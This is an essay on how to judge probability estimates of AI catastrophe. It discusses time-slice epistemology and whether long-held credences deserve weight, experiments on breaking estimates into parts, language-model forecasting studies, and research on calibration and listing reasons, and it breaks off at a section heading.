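In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden denies that a person's past opinions have any special authority over her present ones. He describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who backs one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, yet physicists at a conference who hold the same range of views may all be reasonable. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. He thinks any body of evidence supports only one set of credences, so at most one of Frank's three opinions can be rational. This explanation doesn't assume that people owe their earlier selves consistency, and it gives the breakfast opinion no extra weight for having come first.

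Hedden claims that what a person ought to believe now depends directly only on her present state of mind, and that she should treat her own past and future opinions just as she would treat somebody else's. Sarah Moss calls her similar view *time-slice epistemology*, where a time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. One of Hedden's arguments involves a machine that destroys a woman in New York and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but knowing what evidence the copies have is enough to work out what they should believe.

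A common objection is that people who ignore their past opinions can make bets that together are sure to lose money. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, imagines someone who builds an exact duplicate of herself. On Monday she pays 90 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if she once went to school. By Saturday the duplicate exists and seems to have all her memories, so her present evidence doesn't show which of the two she is. If she lets her confidence fall to 50%, she will sell the ticket back for 60 cents and lose 30 cents whether or not she went to school, and she could have foreseen this on Monday. Hedden replies to earlier arguments of this kind that two people can each act sensibly and still leave both worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.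 He sees a person's earlier and later selves the same way.

Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, gives a more damaging case that doesn't involve duplicates. A man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He unintentionally forgets the study completely and goes on as confidently as before. His beliefs fit the evidence he has at each moment, so the time-slice view has to count him as rational, although discarding evidence is a standard example of irrationality. Carr also imagines someone whose beliefs change at random every minute. This person says she is from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph, and her beliefs are always consistent with each other at the time. Hedden accepts a similar conclusion. He thinks that if a demon kept changing a victim's experiences and erasing her memory of the changes, her shifting beliefs would be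 unfortunate but not irrational.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares the time-slice view to Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because it doesn't move at any single instant. Podgorski argues that reasoning also takes time, so nobody can reason well or badly in an instant. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that there may be rules for reasoning if they derive from more basic rules about single moments. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, take the middle position that people are under pressure to stay consistent over time in particular cases but not in general.

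Carr's objection seems strong enough to show that a person's history matters to how well she has reasoned. But it gives the pollster no reason to prefer old figures, because the man in Carr's example went wrong by keeping an old belief when he should have revised it.

Schwarz thinks, roughly, that people shouldn't change their confidence in response to information they had regarded as irrelevant. The arrival of a questionnaire is irrelevant to whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so on this view the researcher shouldn't move from 20% to 12% merely because someone asked. But this is an objection only to the change, and 20% may have been a poor estimate to begin with. Schwarz also allows exceptions where people have reason to doubt their own rationality.

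### Evidence that people have forgotten

The best argument for standing credences works whichever side is right about time-slices. Schwarz describes someone who hears from a renowned biologist that frogs have three livers, and years later remembers the claim but not the conversation. If she generally gets her beliefs about anatomy from good evidence, then having this belief is evidence that she once had good evidence for it. Hedden can agree, because he thinks people should often defer to their past selves, as they would to a weather forecaster. If you believe that ten years ago you believed you were eating cereal, you should now believe that you were eating cereal then, because your past self could see the bowl.

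Suppose a researcher once spent a year reading sixty case studies of people trying to keep control of dangerous technologies, and put the risk of losing control at 20%. Today she is asked for a new estimate without her notes. She remembers only the four most dramatic cases, three of which ended badly, and arrives at 50%. If Norby is right that people build credences from whatever possibilities come to mind, this probably happens often. Her old figure still reflects the 56 cases she has forgotten, so she would do better to repeat it. An outsider who knows that she did the reading has the same reason to prefer it. But he has no such reason to prefer the "ten percent" that a man picked up at a conference dinner, because that figure was never based on evidence.

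A longer-held belief has also had more time to be challenged. Christensen mentions that people don't usually correct or ridicule what he says about geography, which gives him some reason to trust it. How much surviving challenges supports a belief depends on how likely they were to expose a bad one. Suppose a well-founded estimate survives a tough seminar 90% of the time and a badly founded one survives 50% of the time. If an estimate survives three such seminars, each with different critics and different objections, the odds that it is well founded go up by a factor of (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8. If the audiences would have accepted any estimate, the odds would stay the same no matter how many seminars it survived.

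Even a tough seminar is a limited test of a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom). Critics can attack the reasoning behind a 20% estimate, but they can't look up the right number. By contrast, someone who is wrong about India's population will sooner or later meet a person who knows the answer.

### How old beliefs go wrong

Forgetting the reasons for an old probability makes it valuable, but also makes it hard to keep up to date. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad years earlier than forecasters had expected, and a researcher who had settled on 20% before then should presumably have reconsidered it. If she has forgotten her reasons, however, she can't tell whether she had assumed slow progress.

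Experiments have found that people tend to keep a belief after learning that its original source was unreliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this happens because they don't remember that the belief came from that source. The researcher could also make the opposite mistake and raise her figure when she hears an argument she already took into account years ago.

Nobody can reconsider everything all the time. In another paper, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Podgorski argues that people may leave a question closed until they have a positive reason to reopen it, such as the importance of the answer or a big improvement in their evidence. Both reasons apply to AI catastrophe. Even when someone reasonably leaves a question closed, her current evidence may not support her belief, so a pollster shouldn't trust the belief more just because it was reasonable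 not to reconsider it.

Old opinions may also be borrowed. Hedden points out that Bob's testimony adds less to Alice's if Bob believes the claim because Alice told him. Suppose ten members of a research group have said 20% for a decade, and nine of them got the figure from the tenth. They may have been reasonable to defer to her, but a pollster who counts ten opinions counts one person's evidence ten times. Newcomers borrow figures too, often from the same well-known people, so how long someone has held an opinion doesn't show whether they formed it independently. People who spend years among others who agree with them also hear fewer serious objections, which weakens the argument from survival.

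Finally, a person who has defended a number in public has a motive to avoid people who might change her mind. If she is known for 20%, she may have to explain a move to 5% to colleagues and journalists. The philosopher Roger White, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that one common defence of conservatism would even justify this avoidance. On that defence, if I am sure of something, any change of mind looks to me like a step into error, so I should stay away from challenges. White intends this as an objection, since nobody wants to endorse such an attitude.

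Hedden discusses someone whose bias keeps her away from the conferences and bookshops where she might find contrary evidence. He says her belief is rational if she has no reason to suspect this. Even if he is right, an outsider who has noticed her absence should discount her opinion.

### Firm beliefs and the amount of evidence behind them

People who trust long-held beliefs may be trusting them for their firmness rather than their age. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the *weight* of the evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds to the weight either way. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later developed the idea of *resilience*, which is how little a credence would move in response to a given piece of new evidence. James Joyce, another philosopher, connected weight to resilience. Someone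 with weighty evidence may give the same probability as someone with hardly any, but tends to revise it less after learning something new.

Suppose two engineers, Maya and Tom, are estimating the probability that a monitoring program will catch an AI system's next sabotage attempt. Both began by treating every catch rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1,1). In a Beta(a,b) distribution, the probability that the program catches the next attempt is a/(a + b). Each catch adds 1 to a, and each miss adds 1 to b.

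Maya has seen no tests, so she is still at Beta(1,1) and gives 1/2. Tom has seen 49 catches and 49 misses, which takes him to Beta(50,50), and 50/100 is also 1/2. Then they both watch the program catch three attempts in a row:

- Maya moves to Beta(4,1), and her probability rises from 0.5 to 4/5 = 0.80.
- Tom moves to Beta(53,50), and his rises from 0.5 to 53/103, or about 0.515.

Now suppose that Maya had held her credence of 0.5 for ten years, while Tom had worked his out that morning from a file of test results. Maya's credence would still move by 30 percentage points and Tom's by 1.5, because the calculation doesn't depend on when either credence was formed.

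The example also shows that an average should give more weight to the person with more evidence. Suppose only Maya had seen the three catches, so she said 0.80 and Tom still said 0.5. The midpoint is 0.65, but someone with all the evidence, the three catches and Tom's 98 tests, would say 0.515. To reach that figure by averaging, a pollster would have to give Maya's answer only about 5% of the weight.

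The evidence about AI catastrophe consists of arguments, analogies and observations of present systems, which are much harder to count than Tom's 98 test results. Even Tom should be careful, because 98 tests on a weak AI system might be poor evidence about a stronger one.

Stubbornness can also easily look like resilience. Luis, a third engineer, stays at 0.5 after the three catches because he pays no attention to test results. At that point he looks much like Tom, who has moved by only 1.5 percentage points. The difference would be obvious after 150 catches in a row, when Tom should be at 200/250 = 0.80 and Luis would still be at 0.5. Most of the self-described experts at the Harvard event didn't change their probabilities, which could have been due to either resilience or stubbornness.

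### What age could be a sign of

A pollster who learns only that a respondent's probability estimate is ten years old should therefore hardly change the weight he gives it. He would do better to ask how much relevant evidence went into it, including evidence she has since forgotten, and whether she has revisited it since the evidence changed. He could also ask whether she reached it independently and whether capable critics have tried to talk her out of it. If she has rethought the question on several occasions and averaged the results, her estimate should also contain less occasion noise, the random variation in a person's judgment from one occasion to the next.

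Some of these features take time to acquire, such as a year's worth of objections or reflection on several separate occasions. But an expert who forms a credence on request can still draw on years of reading and look up what she has forgotten.

Researchers can test several of these features without waiting ten years. They can give people more time or information, repeat the question after a delay, or expose people to criticism before they answer, and then compare accuracy on questions with known answers. Neither the conservatives nor their critics have given a good reason to expect old estimates to be more accurate than new ones with the same evidence and scrutiny behind them.

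## Experiments on breaking an estimate into parts

How well decomposition works depends heavily on which parts a person chooses. Shafer and Tversky (1983), in *Weighing Evidence*, illustrate this with the number of eggs the United States produces in a day. You could guess how many chickens the country has and how many eggs each one lays, or you could guess how many people it has, how many eggs each person eats, and how much to add for waste and exports. They think most people would do much better with the second method.

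Suppose a city-dweller estimates daily US egg production twice, first from the number of people and then from the number of hens. She knows that there are about 340 million Americans, thinks each eats between half an egg and a whole egg a day, and adds 10% for waste and exports. That gives her between 340 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 187 million eggs and 340 × 1 × 1.1 = 374 million. When she starts from the hens, she has no idea whether there are 100 million or a billion of them, or whether each lays every day or every other day, so her answer could be anything from 50 million to a billion. If someone then asks her how likely it is that the country produces more than 100 million eggs a day, she can be nearly certain using the first estimate but much less sure using the second. The arithmetic is equally valid both ways, and a poultry farmer, who knows more about hens, might well prefer to start from them.

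Almost none of the participants in decomposition experiments can have had an answer before the experimenter asked. The experiments therefore compare two ways of forming an estimate on request, and can't show whether an estimate formed earlier would have been better than either.

### Estimates of quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. About half answered questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The rest answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes, how many cigarettes a smoker smoked per day, and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes, and the researchers calculated an estimate from their answers. They scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, so if the truth is 10, answers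 of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5.

In one group of students, the median direct answer about tobacco was off by a factor of 103, and the median decomposed answer by a factor of 2.1. The gains were smaller in the other two groups, where the factor fell from 18 to 7.4 and from 9 to 5.7. On the easiest question, the number of American families, students were nearly right with or without decomposition. Across all questions and groups, decomposition did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. It helped mainly by preventing enormous errors. Of the direct answers about tobacco, 64% were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

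Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic also found in 1988 that decomposition improved accuracy, using similar questions. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong examined which of those questions had benefited. On six questions with very large answers and widely differing guesses, direct estimates were off by a factor of 99.3 and decomposed ones by only 3.0. On five with smaller answers and closer agreement, decomposition did slightly worse, with estimates off by a factor of 2.3, against 1.8 for direct estimates. But MacGregor and Armstrong drew the line between large and small answers after seeing the data, so they needed a new test.

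The 280 participants were recruited through advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper and randomly assigned to answer directly or by breaking the estimate into parts. The table gives the average factor by which their answers were off.

| Question | Correct answer | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
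| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
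| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six questions with large answers, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. It did worse on three of the other four questions, and far worse on the one about Argentine immigrants. The calculation for that question included the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of nearly 2. Estimates of each part also varied as much as other participants' direct estimates of the number of immigrants, so splitting the question replaced one hard guess with several.

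People who answered in parts were slightly less confident. They expected 32.6% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, while those who answered directly expected 38.9%. Both groups were badly overconfident, because only 9.0% and 10.9% of their answers, respectively, were that close. Decomposition could prevent errors of a factor of 90, but it didn't make people more likely to get within 10% of the truth.

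In these studies the experimenters chose the parts, and Armstrong and colleagues deliberately picked ones that people knew something about. An expert who works out a p(doom) usually has to choose her own. When Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students devise their own parts for two of the questions, the students did worse on both than 11 others given ready-made parts, though with so few people the difference could be chance. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic had more success with training in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989). Their participants learned to build complete and useful decompositions for checking an estimate, but a false belief about a single fact could still seriously bias the result.

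### How errors in the parts combine

When you multiply estimates, you add their logarithms, and so you also add the errors in those logarithms. Suppose someone splits a quantity into four parts and her error on each has a standard deviation of 0.5 in powers of ten, which means that she is typically off by a factor of about 3. If she answered directly, her standard deviation would be 1.5, or a factor of about 32. If the correlation between the errors in any two parts is *r*, the standard deviation of her total is

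0.5 × √(4 + 12r).

If her errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the total has a standard deviation of 1.0. Her high and low guesses partly cancel out, so she is typically off by a factor of 10, compared with 32 for the direct estimate. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 1.58, or a factor of 38, and the direct estimate is slightly better. The two methods are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.42.

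Errors in the parts of an estimate could become correlated. Someone who is gloomy about AI may give too high a probability at every step of an argument for catastrophe, and someone who trusts AI companies may give one that is too low. Such a bias is a source of persistent error. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of two parts that are each 20% too high, which makes the product 44% too high. With four such parts, the product is more than double what it should be.

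### Estimates of probabilities

The largest gains in these experiments came from questions where people could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. People have less room to overestimate a probability. If the evidence supports a 6% chance of catastrophe, nobody can overestimate it by more than a factor of 17, because no probability is higher than 100%. People can still underestimate it by any factor, or greatly overestimate a tiny probability by answering 5% when the right answer is one in a million. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have as much trouble with tiny numbers as with huge ones, and mention the one-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, but they didn't test any tiny numbers. Their results are therefore a much stronger reason to decompose if the chance of AI catastrophe is extremely small than if it is around 5 or 20%.

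Some studies that mention probabilities in their titles are about quantities. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, studied the probability distributions people give for an uncertain number. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, their participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, but finding a question easier doesn't necessarily make the answer better. Hora and colleagues (1993) found that decomposition gave more accurate answers for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. That fits the pattern for large numbers but is little evidence that decomposition improves estimates of an event's probability.

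One way to decompose an event's probability is to estimate it separately under different conditions. In another of Shafer and Tversky's examples, a college swimmer called Curt is leading a long race at an unusually fast pace. Suppose a spectator gives him a 60% chance of keeping it up, a 90% chance of winning if he does, and a 50% chance of winning if he doesn't. His overall chance of winning is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. If the spectator's three answers have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the error in the 74% has a standard deviation of only about 8 points, because some of the noise cancels out in the weighted average of the two conditional judgments. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a general formula for such errors in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. It shows when decomposing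 should reduce random error, but it is a mathematical model rather than a test of accuracy.

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and through conditional probabilities, and answered the questionnaire more than once. The conditioned probabilities were more accurate and changed less from one occasion to the next. The researchers attribute this to combining the parts, which they think reduced random error and made the answers less extreme. This is the best evidence that decomposition can reduce occasion noise in probabilities, but the questions had known answers, and the students averaged over conditions rather than multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps.

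Our expert got 6% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25), a method hardly anyone has tested. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. The successes they list mostly involve splitting a series of figures, such as monthly sales, into components such as a trend and a seasonal pattern, which the post notes is quite unlike multiplying probabilities for a yes-or-no event. The review also mentions a warning from Paul Goodwin and George Wright that decomposition can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* likewise warns that an analyst who splits up a question that is simpler as a whole may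 reach a worse conclusion than someone who answers it directly.

### How the list of parts changes the answer

Breaking an estimate into parts can also mislead someone who makes no arithmetic mistakes. In the 1990s, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about the causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) calls this effect *unpacking*, in which naming the events that make up a larger event raises its judged probability. Here the higher figure was more accurate, since natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths. People presumably hadn't thought of some natural causes until they saw them listed.

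Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking can also lower a probability when the examples are atypical. If you ask about death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", people may concentrate on the diseases you named and neglect heart disease and cancer, even though "any other disease" covers them. A survey that asks about AI catastrophe "through a war, an engineered disease or any other route" might therefore get higher answers than one that just asks about AI catastrophe. If it named far-fetched routes instead, it might get lower answers, though neither list would give respondents any new evidence about AI.

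The number of items on the list may also matter. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, concerns a bias towards the "ignorance prior", an equal probability for every listed possibility. This bias pulls the total probability of catastrophe towards 50% if the only options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and towards 80% if the list has four kinds of catastrophe and one "no catastrophe".

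Combining the probabilities of several routes to an event can inflate an estimate even further. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of their chances of failing. *CHAIN* (2026), which describes a forecasting system built on a language model, gives an example in which the system found 39 causal chains leading to an event and combined them this way to get a probability of 0.99999. Thirty-nine independent routes, each with only a 26% chance, would produce that figure. The event did happen, but a forecaster can rarely justify so much confidence, and causal chains in a single story are seldom independent. The system then combined this figure with the model's own estimate of 0.60 and ended at 0.84.

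Estimates for a chain of steps that must all happen tend to err in the opposite direction, because when estimating each step, people may forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being hard to control and a 50% chance of being easy to control, and that catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it is easy, so its overall chance of failing is 50%. Someone who multiplies the three overall chances gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

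Multiplying the three safeguards' 50% chances of failure gives 12.5%, which is too low because the failure of one safeguard is a sign that AI is hard to control. Once one has failed, the chance that the next will fail rises to 68%, and once two have failed, the chance that the last will fail is about 76.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765, or about 26%. The same mistake would produce a proportionally larger error in a longer chain, such as Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe. With six safeguards, multiplying the 50% chances would give 1.6%, while the correct answer would be about 13%.

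People are often bad at conditional probabilities even when they get help. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, gave students problems that required them to combine a specific piece of evidence with the base rate, which is how common something is in general. Students who got no help ignored the base rate, as did those who first listed the relevant factors. Those who received a step-by-step method did better on the problem it was for, but no better than the others on the next one. A tutorial worked best, but even after it, only 42% of answers to one problem and 31% to the other came within 10 percentage points of the correct probability. An expert who splits p(doom) into conditional steps relies on a skill that many people lack, though the researchers found that students could learn it fairly easily.

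### Tests with language models

Researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models, which can answer hundreds of questions both ways without remembering their earlier answers. They usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

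Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 different instructions on four models, including GPT-4o, with 100 forecasting questions. Telling the models to break the event into components raised the Brier score (higher is worse) by 0.007, and telling them to make a Fermi estimate raised it by 0.008. Both increases were small enough to be chance. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts with a probability and adjusts it for each piece of evidence, made the forecasts clearly worse, raising the score by 0.030. These models are now well out of date.

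Newer models give a similar result for explicit Bayesian calculation. In Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a model searched for evidence step by step and revised an overall probability as it went. Murphy also had the model estimate how strongly each piece of evidence favoured the event, then combined those estimates with a formula. The combined estimate was less accurate than the model's overall probability.

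*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. For each of 500 questions, one model wrote three to five sub-questions, and another researched them and gave a probability for each. Gemini 3 Pro then used all this material to make the final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the sub-questions. But the improvement may be due to the extra research done for the sub-questions, some of which was two days more recent. Gemini also used the sub-questions' probabilities to inform a single overall judgment, rather than multiplying them together.

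Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave Fermi problems to five fairly small models. In one condition, the models only listed the factors, and a program multiplied them to produce the answer. The share of answers off by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that correct arithmetic doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong factors. Error was about 5% lower when they gave each model a template for splitting up the problem, but that difference could have been chance.

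Choosing good parts in advance seems to be hard for larger models too. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast the same event many times and recorded the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked models to predict those questions beforehand. The predictions matched the disagreements less often than random pairing would have. Before one basketball game, for instance, a model predicted that free throws would be a key issue, but its forecasts differed over matters such as how many times one team had forced its opponent to lose the ball in an earlier game. This suggests that a list of parts written before any thinking may leave out much of what the thinking later depends on. It isn't direct evidence about accuracy, because the questions on which a model's forecasts disagree aren't necessarily the ones that decide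 the game.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that GPT-5.1 often gives inconsistent probabilities for related questions. For example, its probabilities for several events may not add up to 1 even when exactly one of them must happen. Adjusting the probabilities to make them consistent improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Having a second model reconcile the forecasts using both the probabilities and GPT-5.1's reasoning for each one improved it by 9.3%. Averaging ten separate answers to the original question improved it by 6.6%, so much of the benefit was available without asking related questions.

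The models in these tests did best when they used the parts to inform an overall judgment, and worse when a formula turned the parts into the answer. A formula helped the students who estimated tobacco production, but researchers had chosen the parts for them. An expert who multiplies probabilities in a spreadsheet to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe is in a position more like the models', because she has to choose the steps herself. It would be sensible for her to compare the product with her overall impression and, if they differ, look for the reason.

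### Questions with no known answer

Shafer and Tversky compare a decomposition to a plan for surveying land. Surveyors can test different plans on a plot whose measurements they already know and keep the most accurate one. Shafer and Tversky argue that this isn't always possible for probabilities. Someone who has broken down the chance of AI catastrophe has no known answer to check against, so she has to judge the decomposition by how well she could answer each question and how convincing the whole argument is.

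MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a more practical check that also doesn't require knowing the true answer. Before relying on a decomposition, they would give the question to about 20 people and compare how much the direct answers, the answers to each part, and the combined answers vary. If the direct answers vary least, they suggest using those. Someone using this check would have correctly avoided decomposing the question about Argentine immigrants, where the combined answers varied much more than the direct ones.

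Agreement can be misleading, however, if everyone makes the same mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that about 90% of the variation in a typical small model's errors came from mistakes it repeated every time it answered the same question. When they let several copies of a model discuss their answers, disagreement among the copies fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. A group of AI researchers who have all read the same few arguments could likewise agree closely about every step and still be wrong.

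It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from splitting the question and how much from the extra thought it takes. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* raised this problem, and the results of Armstrong and colleagues give it some support. They told two of their groups that the questions would take less than 15 minutes, and told the last group to use the full 15 minutes. The median direct answer about tobacco was off by factors of 103 and 18 in the first two groups but only 9 in the last, which left less error for decomposition to reduce. The groups also differed in other ways, such as the order and wording of the questions, so time may not be the reason. The forum post proposes a fairer test, in which forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question whether or not they decompose it, and estimates that four people could make 70 such forecasts in under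 six hours.

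## Experiments on first answers and considered answers

If extra thinking explains some of the benefit of decomposition, people should also do better when they stop to reason without splitting the question into parts. Psychologists have tested this in many ways, with conflicting results. They have also graded answers against different standards. They can check a prediction about a basketball game against the result, but they can only compare a student's opinion of a jam with someone else's opinion.

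### When giving reasons makes a judgment worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed with the experts less than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons can rely on poor criteria, and that people who rate every attribute see the options as more alike than they are.

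Both studies measured only agreement with experts. Liking a jam that experts dislike isn't a mistake in the way that predicting the wrong winner of a game is. Direct replications of the jam study are also hard to find, which is a concern for a result from 49 people.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude after listing reasons need not be harmful, and might even make it better informed. But they suggest that people sometimes change their minds because a reason against their original attitude happens to come to mind. An expert who has to justify her 5% might remember a talk about AI accidents that she heard weeks before, and move to 10%. In that case, giving reasons would add occasion noise.

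The basketball evidence is more relevant to forecasting because the predictions can be checked against results. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games* (1999), Halberstadt and Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight round-of-16 games in the US men's college tournament, in 1995 and 1996. Those who first listed reasons for their predictions were less accurate than those who didn't. One possible explanation is that listing reasons may have encouraged them to rely on specific things they knew about basketball and neglect the teams' past results. In another study of basketball predictions, Kiesler and colleagues found that more knowledgeable people did worse because they made this mistake.

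However, two tournaments provide only 16 games. If listing reasons makes people slightly more likely to pick underdogs, they will do worse in a year when the favourites win and better in a year of upsets. Recruiting more fans to predict the same games wouldn't show which kind of year is typical.

### Whether distraction beats deliberation

Some psychologists have claimed that people facing a complicated choice do best if they stop thinking about it for a while. In a typical experiment, participants read about several cars or apartments, then either think about them or spend the same time on an unrelated task before choosing. The experimenters make one option the best by giving it the most good features, rather than relying on expert taste or an outside fact.

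Later experiments have not supported the claim that distraction improves decisions. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker tested 98 Australian students and failed to reproduce a well-known 2006 result by Dijksterhuis and colleagues. He then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction helps. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would produce the effect and reported further failures. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran a much larger experiment, with 399 people, designed to give the effect its best chance of appearing, and found no advantage for distraction. Their meta-analysis showed that the earlier positive results came from small studies, which are more likely to produce such results by chance.

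The failure of these experiments doesn't show that deliberation is better than distraction, since the two could be equally good. But it removes one defence of quick answers. The image-recognition researcher who typed 5% between two other tasks can't claim that her unconscious mind had reached a better answer than an afternoon of thought would have.

### Reasons against one's own answer

People tend to overrate the chance that their answers are right. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that this happens because people focus on the evidence for an answer once they have picked it. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They answered ten questions this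 way. For another ten, they first spent about three minutes per question writing down every reason they could find for and against both answers.

On the ordinary questions, the volunteers were 72.0% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they listed reasons, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, which cut the gap to 2.8 points, though the increase in right answers could have been chance. Their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so on the ordinary questions overconfidence cancelled almost all the benefit of the volunteers' knowledge.

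A second experiment tested whether the kind of reason mattered. Another 200 volunteers chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points for both experiments.

| What people wrote down | People analysed | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
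| One reason for their answer | 66 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against their answer | 55 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Calibration improved significantly only for the people who listed every reason and those who gave one reason against their answer. Writing down a supporting reason did not significantly improve it, which suggests that effort alone is not enough. Koriat and colleagues advise people to work harder at weighing evidence, but expect this to achieve little unless people look for reasons they might be wrong.

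Giving one reason of each kind helped surprisingly little. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the opposing reasons in this group were often just qualifications of the supporting ones. They tried again with 44 people who wrote their reasons before choosing an answer, and saw no improvement. Even among the volunteers who listed everything, confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons they gave for it (a correlation of 0.56) but had almost no relation to the strength of the reasons for the other answer (0.03).

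Two of the same researchers later questioned methods that reduce overconfidence. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest that such methods may simply hint to people how to change their numbers, without giving them a better sense of how much they know. A volunteer asked to explain why she might be wrong can easily guess that she should sound less sure. If nearly everyone is overconfident, taking the hint improves their answers.

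That would be a problem for anyone using the method on p(doom), because the hint pushes every answer towards 50%. An expert who says 5% would have to think of reasons to expect a catastrophe and might move up to 10%, while one who says 95% might come down to 85%. Koriat and colleagues could check that people had been too sure of their answers about the Sabines, but nobody can check whether either expert is too sure.

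### Asking the same person again

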